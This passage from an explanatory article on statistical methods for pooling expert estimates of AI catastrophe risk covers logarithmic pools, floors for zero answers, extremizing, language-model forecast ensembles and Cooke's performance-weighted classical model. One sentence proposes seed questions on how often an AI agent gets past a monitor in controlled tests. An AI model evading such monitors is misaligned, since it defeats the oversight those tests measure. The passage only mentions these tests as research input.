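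They regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment. Choosing the logarithmic rule means treating 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while choosing the quadratic rule means treating them as nearly the same. Neyman thinks your reasons for choosing a scoring rule should also influence which pool you use.

This may be a reason to use the logarithmic pool for AI catastrophes, since limits on risk often involve very small probabilities, but the guaranteed improvement is small when estimates are far apart. For the five-expert panel, reporting 0.10% improves on the random expert's logarithmic penalty by 0.022, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Reporting the linear pool's 2.2% improves on it by 0.0008 if there is no catastrophe and by 3.1 if there is. Under the theorem, 0.10% is better because only the worst-case improvements count, 0.022 against 0.0008. Someone who cares most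 about being wrong when the catastrophe happens would have reason to prefer 2.2%, even under the logarithmic rule.

### Zeros and floors

A single answer of 0% or 100% forces the pooled probability to that value. If one expert answers 0% and another 100%, the pooled probability is undefined because, as Neyman and Roughgarden note, the calculation would have to add positive and negative infinity.

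Sometimes it is right for one person's zero to rule out an outcome. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, a coin is tossed twice. You see that the first toss is heads, and a colleague sees that the second is tails. You each give zero to the two sequences you can rule out, so the logarithmic pool puts all its probability on heads-tails, the actual sequence. The average leaves half of the probability on sequences that one of you knows to be impossible.

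Nobody has observed anything that rules out an AI catastrophe, so an expert who answers zero probably means that the probability is too small to bother with. The analyst has to replace the zero with a small number, called a floor, or leave the expert out. Suppose the fifth member of the five-expert panel answers zero instead of 0.001%.

| Treatment of answers below the floor | Geometric mean of odds |
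|---|---|
| Raise them to 1% | 1.6% |
| Raise them to 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Raise them to one in a million | 0.065% |
| Raise them to one in a billion | 0.016% |
| Raise them to one in a trillion | 0.004% |
| Leave out the expert who answered zero | 0.32% |

The analyst's choice of floor moves the result by a factor of about 400, more than the difference between the geometric mean of odds and the linear pool. An analyst may make this choice without noticing. For example, a questionnaire that accepts nothing below 1% has the same effect as the first row, and it raises three of the five answers, not just the zero.

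Excluding an expert who answers zero means that the most skeptical answer possible can raise the pooled estimate. If the fifth expert lowers their answer from 0.001% to one in a billion, the pooled figure falls from 0.10% to 0.016%. If they answer zero and the analyst excludes them, it rises to 0.32%.

Very low answers cause the same trouble to a lesser degree. Mennen argues that when a panel averages log-odds, one unreliable member can move the result as far as they like, whereas in an average of probabilities each of 100 members can move it by at most one percentage point. A larger panel reduces this effect too. In a panel of 100, cutting one person's answer a thousandfold lowers the geometric mean of odds by only about 7%. In the other direction, one high answer can keep the average of probabilities above a limit of 0.1%.

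Neyman and Roughgarden ran into the problem when they designed a method for learning experts' weights from their forecasts over time. If an expert gives a minuscule probability to something that then happens, the penalty can be so large that no later success makes up for it. To prove that the method works, they had to assume that the experts are calibrated, or at least that none of them understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. That assumption is reasonable for weather forecasters, but checking it for people who give a probability of one in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of similar forecasts, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

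### How the outcomes are divided

The logarithmic pool also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose expert A gives a biological catastrophe a 10% chance and a cyber catastrophe 0.01%, expert B gives the reverse, and at most one of the two can happen. Both experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 10.01%, so if the analyst asks only about "any catastrophe", the pooled probability is also 10.01%. If the analyst instead pools over three outcomes (biological catastrophe, cyber catastrophe and neither), the combined probability of the two catastrophes is about 0.7%.

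If the analyst pools over three outcomes, the geometric mean is √(0.1 × 0.0001), or about 0.32%, for each kind of catastrophe and 89.99% for "neither". After rescaling, each kind has a probability of about 0.35%, for a total of 0.7%. Both experts give a catastrophe about 14 times that probability. Applying the geometric mean of odds to each kind separately and adding the results gives almost the same total, 0.66%.

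Dividing up the safe outcomes has the opposite effect. Suppose the two experts still give 10.01% to a catastrophe, but A gives 80% to AI progress stalling and 9.99% to AI advancing safely, while B reverses those two figures.

| Outcomes on the list | Pooled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 10% |
| Biological catastrophe; cyber catastrophe; neither | 0.7% |
| Catastrophe; AI progress stalls; AI advances safely | 15% |

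The linear pool gives 10% for all three lists because it satisfies marginalization. With the logarithmic pool, splitting the catastrophe into kinds never raises its probability, and splitting the safe outcomes never lowers it. The probability stays the same if the experts agree on the proportions within the part that the analyst splits. The effect is therefore largest for panels of specialists who each worry about their own field, as is common for panels on AI risk.

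In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Sevilla defends pooling log-odds against Mennen's version of this problem, the example of A, B and C from the last section. Pooling over all three outcomes gives the correct probability of one third for each. The problem arises when the analyst merges B and C into "not A" before pooling. Sevilla attributes it to the merging, because evidence about three outcomes has no fixed strength as evidence about two. A reader gave the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing heads counts against the coin being fair if the only alternative is that it is two-headed, but proves that it is fair if the only alternative is that it is two-tailed.

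Mennen replied that the inconsistency comes from the experts' disagreement about B and C, which affects the calculation with three outcomes but not the one with two. These diagnoses are similar, and an analyst can't use either to decide which list of outcomes to use. Sevilla advises working at the right level of detail but says he does not know how to identify it.

Pooling over a longer list of possibilities can work better. The two people who watched different tosses of a coin recovered only half their evidence when they pooled their opinions about its bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg, building on a result by Baccelli and Stewart, show that the pair would recover all of it by pooling their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses. They add that it would be easier for the pair to tell each other what they saw.

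In the biological and cyber example, the right list depends on the reason for the low answers. If A has good evidence against a cyber catastrophe and B has good evidence against a biological one, the example is like the beds, and 0.7% is reasonable. But A may be a biologist who put 0.01% on cyberattacks because they had never thought much about them, and B may be a security specialist who did the same for biology. Then each expert's figure for the other's field should get little weight. Roche's version of the pool, which uses each specialist's odds only for their own field, gives a total of 18%.

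## Extremizing: pushing the pooled figure further out

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from a reference point, usually 50%, so 30% might become 20% and 70% might become 80%. Analysts do this because a group's average can be more cautious than its combined evidence warrants. In the earlier example, two experts' independent evidence moved each from 50% to 25%. The correct combined probability was 10%, but the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 25%.

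### Why an average can be too cautious

In an example from Toby Ord, A, B and C each get one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you the probability that C will win. Both answer 50%. Either of them would have answered 0% if they held the King, so C must have it, and the probability that C wins is 100%. Both answers were correct for someone who had seen one card, but any average of them is 50%.

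Two people estimating the chance that a coin lands heads would both answer 50%, and their average would be right. Ord concludes that no formula can suit every panel unless the analyst assumes something about how the experts' information combines.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the excess caution in pooled forecasts to random error and to forecasters' allowance for their own ignorance.

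Random error can bias an average of probabilities because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end of the scale are lopsided. Suppose the right probability is 0.1%, and one expert's odds are ten times too high while another's are ten times too low. Their answers are about 1% and 0.01%, which average about 0.5%, roughly five times too high. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%, because the two errors cancel in log-odds. Baron and colleagues conclude that random error pushes the average towards 50% but does not affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds.

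Forecasters also give less extreme probabilities because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. That is sensible for each of them, but the group has seen more evidence than any one member, and averaging their answers keeps everyone's caution. An analyst cannot fix this by switching between the mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds, because it affects all three.

Some researchers use "extremizing" for the switch from the ordinary average to the geometric mean of odds. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares ways to pool language models' judgments, treats the geometric mean of odds as an extremized version of the ordinary average. On the five-expert panel, that switch alone lowers the figure from 2.2% to 0.10%. By this usage, an analyst who then extremizes the geometric mean is extremizing a second time.

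### Raising the odds to a power

The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power a, the extremizing factor:

extremized odds = Oᵃ

Here O is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Extremizing multiplies the experts' average log-odds by a. A factor of 1 changes nothing, a factor above 1 pushes the probability away from 50%, and a factor between 0 and 1 pulls it back towards 50%. For the two experts who both say 25%, the odds are 1/3. A factor of 2 squares them to 1/9, which gives the correct 10%.

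The five-expert panel has an average log-odds of −6.884. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −10.327, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0033%.

| Extremizing factor | Pooled probability | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 0.10% | 980 |
| 1.5 | 0.0033% | 31,000 |
| 1.73 | 0.00066% | 150,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.0000034% | 30 million |

These factors change everyday forecasts much less. A factor of 1.5 turns 30% into 22%, and a factor of 2.5 turns it into 11%. On the five-expert panel, the same two factors divide the result by about 30 and about 30,000. The last two figures in the table are lower than any of the five experts' answers.

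The right extremizing factor depends on how much evidence the experts share. Tammet and colleagues show that if two sources started at 50% and have independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied together, which means a factor of 2. If both sources are repeating the same evidence, the factor should be 1. They also consider two sources with independent evidence who both overstate their log-odds by a factor k. The right extremizing factor is then 2/k, which equals 1 when k is 2 and falls below 1 when k is larger. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the term "anti-extremizing" for an adjustment that makes the pooled forecast less extreme.

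If five experts started at 50% and had entirely independent evidence, the extremizing factor would be 5, and the pooled probability of the catastrophe would be about one in a quadrillion, which few people would accept. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and test results, so the right factor for them is surely much lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

### The choice of reference point

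Raising the odds to a power greater than 1 pushes the result away from 50%, because 50% is the probability with log-odds of zero. That makes sense if someone who knew nothing about the question would answer 50%. For a rare event, extremizing can move a forecast from above the base rate to below it, which turns evidence for the event into evidence against it.

Suppose two experts start from a 1% probability of some catastrophe. Each finds independent evidence for it and moves to 5%. Their odds rise from 1/99 to 1/19, so each expert's evidence favors the catastrophe by a factor of about 5.2. Applying both factors to the starting odds gives a probability of 21.5%. Multiplying the experts' final odds instead gives 0.28%, lower than the 1% they started from.

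Tammet and colleagues explain the error as counting the prior twice. A prior is the probability someone gives before seeing the evidence in question. Each expert's final odds already include the low prior, so the analyst has to divide it out once. An extremizing formula that allows for this needs a reference point:

pooled log-odds = r + a(m − r)

Here m is the average of the experts' log-odds and r is the log-odds of the reference point. The formula multiplies the distance between m and r by a. If r is zero, it reduces to the usual formula. For the two experts at 5%, a reference point of 1% and a factor of 2 give the correct 21.5%.

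The five-expert panel can use the same formula with a reference point of one in a million:

1. The log-odds of one in a million are −13.816.
2. The panel's average, −6.884, is 6.931 above that.
3. Multiplying the distance by 1.5 gives 10.397.
4. Adding it to −13.816 gives log-odds of −3.419, or a probability of about 3.2%.

A factor of 1.5 makes the panel's answer about 30 times lower than 0.10% if the reference point is 50%, and about 30 times higher if the reference point is one in a million.

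| Reference point | Result with a factor of 1.5 | Result with a factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0033% | 0.0000034% |
| 10% | 0.0098% | 0.00009% |
| 1% | 0.033% | 0.0033% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 3.2% |
| One in a million | 3.2% | 97% |

With a factor of 1.5, dividing the reference point by 100 makes the result about ten times higher, as long as the probabilities are small. The 97% in the last row comes from a panel on which nobody answered more than 10%. The calculation assumes that five experts who went from one in a million to an average of 0.1% found a great deal of evidence for the catastrophe, most of it not shared between them, but that evidence does not exist if they never held such a low prior.

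The reference point also matters in Ord's card game. If it is 50%, no factor can move a pooled figure of 50%. But someone who had seen no cards would give C a one-in-three chance, and with that as the reference point, a factor of 2 raises the pooled figure to 67%. That is in the right direction but still well short of 100%.

### A guarantee for a known prior

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out how much to extremize when the analyst knows the prior but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. Their method averages the experts' forecasts and then moves the average away from the prior:

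X = prior + d × (average − prior)

They illustrate it with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two experts each see a different toss, and both tosses come up heads. Each expert should put the chance of heads at 2/3, but someone who saw both tosses would put it at 3/4. The experts' average of 2/3 is 1/6 above the prior of 1/2, and multiplying that distance by a factor d of 1.5 gives the correct 3/4.

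The analyst generally cannot work out the ideal factor because it depends on how the evidence is spread among the experts. It equals the number of experts if their signals are independent and the quantity is the sum of those signals, but it is 1 if they have all seen the same evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore looked for a factor that does well even when an adversary spreads the evidence to make the method do badly. They measure how much the method reduces expected squared error compared with reporting the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve.

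The adversary needs some limits. Suppose two experts each see one of two coin tosses, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each expert can only say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from their forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that a piece of evidence generally adds less when more is already known. Their exact condition is that, for any two groups of experts, revealing one expert's evidence to both groups never makes it harder for one group to predict what the other believes.

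Ord's card example does not meet this condition. Seeing A's card alone gives a quarter of the possible reduction in squared error relative to the prior, and seeing B's card as well gives the other three quarters.

Under the condition, these are the shares of the possible improvement that each method guarantees:

| Method | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust an expert picked at random | 50% | 20% |
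| Average the forecasts | 70.6% | 33.6% |
| Average, then extremize away from the prior | 76.0% | 41.2% |

For two experts, no method of any kind can guarantee more than 76.0%. Without the prior, no method can guarantee more than 36% for five experts, so most of the gain from extremizing depends on knowing it. The recommended factor for k experts is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the panel grows.

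The guarantee applies to forecasts of quantities that can take any value, such as economic growth, and the method adjusts the average, not the log-odds. With a prior of one in a million, it raises the five-expert panel's average from 2.2% to 3.4%. With a prior of 10%, it gives −1.9%, which is not a valid probability. Squared error is also a poor guide to rare events, since forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% get nearly the same score.

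Jaime Sevilla avoids impossible probabilities by applying the same factor to log-odds, and now tentatively recommends this as a default. Neyman, asked about the idea, warned that the paper's result does not clearly carry over. He found it unclear what a "prior" would mean for a panel of forecasters and thought past forecasts would be a better basis for choosing the factor. He also suspects that analysts should extremize less when experts agree closely, because close agreement suggests that they share more information. This reasoning may not justify extremizing more for the divided panels on AI risk, because their disagreement seems to come partly from different starting points, which does not suggest that they hold separate evidence.

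### Who could supply the reference point for an AI risk

The prior in these results is the probability that all the experts would have given before any of them saw their own evidence. Panels on AI catastrophe may not share such a prior. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the skeptics and the concerned group started from different base rates. An analyst who extremizes has to choose one of these rates or make up another, and the table of reference points shows that this choice can matter more than anything the experts said.

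The baseline to extremize from is sometimes easier to choose for a single step in a chain. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, every expert started from the same 25% chance that the criminals would succeed without AI. If the four members of one group had all ended at 40% for a task and the three members of the other at 28%, which is close to their real answers, the geometric mean of odds would be 35%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 away from 25% would raise that to 40%, while extremizing by the same factor away from 50% would lower it to 28%.

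The 25% figure is a more sensible reference point than 50% because it was the experts' shared starting point. But it describes criminals without AI, and an expert who had seen no test results might already expect AI to help them somewhat. The right reference point would be the experts' estimate for criminals with an AI system of unknown ability, which a modeler could ask for before sharing the test results.

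A reader of Sevilla's proposal suggested other sources for the reference point. If a panel answered the same question last year, the analyst could use its pooled figure. This works only if the old figure was sensible, since any error in the first panel's base rate would carry over to this year's result. The analyst could also recruit a separate panel of people with training in calibration but no special knowledge, and ask them to answer without much research, to approximate the view of an informed outsider. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had spent eight weeks reading and arguing about AI, so their final answers could not serve this purpose.

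It is also unclear whether extremizing suits panels whose members have talked. Under the Delphi method or the IDEA protocol, each member's final answer should already reflect much of what the others know, which removes part of the reason for extremizing. The experts in the pilot by Murray and colleagues also shared information, since they worked from identical test results. A modeler who does extremize would do better to use first-round answers than second-round ones, although first-round answers still contain the misunderstandings that discussion is supposed to clear up.

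### Extremizing forecasts from language models

Researchers have recently tested extremizing on language models, which can answer thousands of questions whose outcomes soon become known. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, and a statistical correction produces the final probability.

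The correction counters language models' tendency to hedge towards 50%. One model was asked whether a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years would survive the next month. It estimated a chance of more than 99% for any given week, but answered 97% to allow for unknown risks. The record survived the month. Alur and colleagues suspect that this hedging comes from training on human feedback.

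They tried several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting ability, and compared Brier scores, where lower is better. Two of the corrections use the factor √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden, which avoids fitting a factor to the same questions used for testing.

| Correction to the pooled forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Factor of √3, applied to the average probability | 0.1076 |
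| Factor of √3, applied to the mean of the log-odds | 0.1085 |
| Factor fitted to other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Factor fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

The fixed factor improved the score by 5.6%. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for the human superforecasters who had answered the same questions, so the humans' pooled forecasts were also too close to 50%. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Moving a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024 when the event happens. The test is therefore good evidence that extremizing helps in the middle of the scale, but almost no evidence about whether a catastrophe forecast of 0.1% should become 0.0007%. Alur and colleagues extremized away from 50%, whereas the guarantee behind their factor holds for a known prior.

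A year later, another team that included Rohan Alur got the opposite result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). They tried Platt scaling on forecasts by a newer model, GPT-5.1, for 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from data series. Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope and can also add a constant. A slope above 1 extremizes the forecast. The correction worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs of the model improved it by 6.6%. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues seem to have corrected single forecasts, which have more random error than an average of ten, and a slope above 1 magnifies that error along with the signal. The newer model may also hedge less.

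Platt scaling also made the forecasts less consistent with one another. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100% grew by 28%. Extremizing can cause such violations. When three outcomes are equally likely, for example, a factor of √3 pushes each forecast away from 50%, from 33.3% down to 23.1%, and the total falls to 69%. A modeler who divided an AI catastrophe into kinds and extremized the probability of each one separately would have the same problem. Extremizing away from one third instead of 50% would leave the three forecasts unchanged.

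*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combined pairs of weaker language models, also gives little support to extremizing. A linear pool with learned weights did better than all the rules based on log-odds, including one that multiplied the log-odds by a scaling factor.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also uses Platt scaling, with a constant as well as a slope. The constant does the same job as the reference point r. In the formula with r, the part that does not depend on the experts is (1 − a)r, so a slope of 1.5 with a reference point of one in a million is the same as a slope of 1.5 with a constant of 6.9. The researchers fitted an extra constant for each source of questions, because the model was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Fitting these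 constants takes many resolved questions from each source, and there are none for AI catastrophe scenarios.

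## Weighting experts by tested performance

An analyst can also test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a risk researcher at Delft University of Technology, developed with colleagues in the late 1980s. It is a linear pool whose weights come from the experts' scores on seed questions, which are questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Analysts have used it in dozens of commissioned studies, on subjects including ice sheets and carp in Lake Erie.

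### Scoring the experts

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, called quantiles (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. For example, an expert asked how many hospitals ransomware will hit next year might answer 100, 250 and 700.

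The three numbers mark out four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how far the expert's record departs from this pattern. If there are M seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in the four intervals, the analyst calculates

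r = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The value of r is zero if the record matches the pattern exactly, and rises as the two diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of r in a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least this bad by chance.

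Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | r | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal record | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15.7 | 0.0013 |

Only about one true value in ten should fall outside an expert's range, but six of the ten fell outside B's. A's score is about 420 times higher. A score of 1 on ten questions would require fractional counts in the intervals, so the best possible score is 0.83, for a record of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

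An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range of the panel's answers, extended a little at each end. Suppose the question is about a percentage, the range is 0 to 100, and an expert answers 30, 50 and 70. Their four intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, so the information score is

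0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) = 0.55

An expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 gives a narrower range and scores about 1.2. The analyst averages these scores over all the seed questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and calibration dominates. In a collection of older studies that Hanea and Nane examined, the information scores of 322 experts ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, about a 15-fold difference. Even if B were 15 times as informative as A, A would still outweigh B by 28 to 1.

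Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. To set the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, pools the experts who reach it, and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cutoff that gives the highest-scoring pool. Cooke's mathematical reason for the cutoff is that it gives experts an incentive, over a long series of questions, to state what they really believe.

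Finally, the analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each interval, then takes the weighted average of the distributions.

### The five-expert panel after a test

Suppose one member of the five-expert panel has a record like A's, the other four have records like B's, and all five are equally informative. The pooled probability then depends on which expert has the better record.

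| Answer of the expert who scored best | Pool without a cutoff | Pool with a cutoff that excludes the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.036% | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 0.027% | 0.001% |

With the cutoff, the pool equals the best scorer's answer, so it could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10% depending on who does best on the ten seed questions. Without the cutoff, the four low scorers still have some influence. If the expert who answered 0.001% scores best, the expert who answered 10% gets only 1/424 of the weight, but that is enough to keep the pool at 0.027%.

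If several experts pass the cutoff, the result depends mainly on the highest estimate among them, as in any linear pool. For example, if the experts who answered 10% and 0.001% both pass with equal scores, the result is about 5%. The test therefore affects the result mainly through whether the most worried expert passes.

Experts on real panels often get very unequal scores. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Of the 322 experts, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, a common threshold for calling a record poor. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted pool had the same scores as the best single expert, as happens when one person gets all the weight.

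Hanea and Nane defend giving some experts zero weight. They argue that other panelists have usually contributed the same knowledge, and that the excluded experts still help to set the range over which the analyst builds everyone's distributions. The second argument doesn't apply to a panel that gives single probabilities for a catastrophe. There is no range to set, so an expert with zero weight has no influence on the answer.

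### Does performance weighting help?

In 32 of the 33 studies, the classical model's performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information, scored on the same questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because the analyst chose the weights and the cutoff to do well on those questions.

A fairer test would use the target questions, but their true answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the pool on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no difference between the methods, a result at least this good would occur about 0.1% of the time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) have since added 16 studies to the collection.

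Performance weights scored about 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only about 1.4 times as high on held-out questions. Their calibration score was about 75% of the equal-weight score, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Performance weighting therefore produced narrower ranges that were somewhat less reliable.

The results also varied a lot between studies. In one, called San Diego, performance weights scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the questions that set them, but less than half as high as equal weights on new questions. Cooke designed the classical model, and the study grades pools by the same product that determines the weights. Someone who wants a single good estimate and does not care how narrow the ranges are might judge the methods differently.

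Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 62 earlier studies by Eggstaff and colleagues, with 75 million predictions on held-out questions. The median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth than that of the equal-weight pool 74% of the time. Hanea and Nane read the wider literature as less favorable to performance weighting. They say equal weights often give good central estimates, and that the advantage of performance weights is in describing uncertainty.

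The equal-weight pool is also better calibrated than most individual experts. It scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy in only one of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Because the linear pool keeps every expert's plausible values, its range is wide enough to include most of the true values. Averaging the experts' quantiles gives a narrower range. If one expert gives quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 and another gives 40, 50 and 60, the averaged range is 22.5 to 42.5, which lies mostly between the two experts' ranges. Quantile averaging scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

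Some earlier tests found little or no gain from performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the rest and used the pool to predict the answer to the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the analysis to 40.

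Cooke argues that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the other nine tosses, and the pool gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. A removed head also gets 32%. Over all ten tosses, this procedure gives the results a probability about 87 times lower than the original pool does.

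By this argument, the critics' test may understate the gain, but a single question can also change the weights a great deal. This is also true with quantiles. If one of expert B's four lowest true values had fallen in the second interval, B's calibration score would have been 0.014, about ten times higher. Colson and Cooke found that weights became reasonably stable only when they used about 70% or more of a study's seed questions.

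Small differences in calibration scores can also be meaningless. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges on ten questions and differed only in four of their middle estimates. The expert whose four estimates were exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the scoring counts a true value equal to the middle estimate as part of the second interval. Hanea and Nane advise against treating one good score as better than another. They also say that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions, and recommend at least 15 for a typical workshop.

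### Seed questions for AI harm

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions whose answers nobody knows yet and that cover the same subject as the target questions. If none are available, they accept past results that the experts have not seen, or predictions about a related subject. The examples below apply their ranking to AI misuse.

| | Answer will be known soon | Answer exists, but experts have not seen it |
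|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Best: the result of a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work | Acceptable: figures from a confidential report on AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Neighboring subject | Acceptable: the number of ransomware attacks next quarter | Last resort: losses from an older computer worm, in unpublished insurance records |

Seed questions are harder to find for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The closest may be questions about the results of controlled tests, such as how often an AI agent gets past a monitor.

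Doing well on seed questions may not mean that an expert is good at estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a long dispute about this. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that seed questions mostly test how well people express uncertainty, so someone who knows little about a subject but admits it can outscore a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to expect this person to do better on the target questions. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why calibration should not carry over to those questions.

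For AI catastrophes, Bolger and Rowe's objection seems the more serious. Rae and Alexander argue that every kind of expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and people do not understand the causes well, and both apply here. An expert may know how uncertain to be about next quarter's ransomware figures but not about an event that has never happened.

Most of the evidence for the classical model also comes from questions about quantities, such as costs or concentrations, whereas a catastrophe estimate is the probability of an event. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same form as the target questions, because skill at one kind of estimate may not transfer to another. Two studies they cite found a negative relationship between experts' skill at giving quantiles and their skill at judging how quantities depend on one another.

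Cooke also proposed a version of the model for event probabilities, but few analysts have used it. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains that tests of event probabilities need many more seed questions, because the scores are unstable. A panel of busy specialists would not answer hundreds of questions, but a forecasting tournament can ask that many. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran one from 2011 to 2015 with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions about world events, most of which resolved within a year. Organizers can identify skilled forecasters from a record like that.

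An analyst could avoid this problem by testing experts on the quantities in a risk model, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, instead of on the probability of the catastrophe. The classical model suits these quantities, and records of past attacks could supply seed questions. But this would leave the chain of conditional probabilities untested.

Analysts without seed questions have tried weighting experts by signs of good judgment. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* compares 21 pooling methods, many of which give more weight to experts with narrower ranges, more reasons for their answers, higher quiz scores or more willingness to change their minds after discussion. In one data set, participants predicted whether 25 social science findings would hold up in a repeat study. The 21 methods' Brier scores on these predictions ranged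 only from about 0.11 to 0.15. Most of the weighted methods did slightly better than the simple average, but the researchers could not say whether the gain justified the effort of collecting the extra information.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who make accurate predictions also give lower estimates of risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists who did not yet know the results of a laboratory trial. In that trial, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks in rebuilding a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and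 producing a virus in cells.

| | Completed all three tasks with internet only | Completed all three with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters gave the most accurate answers, followed by the median biosecurity expert and then virologists, who had the most laboratory knowledge. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

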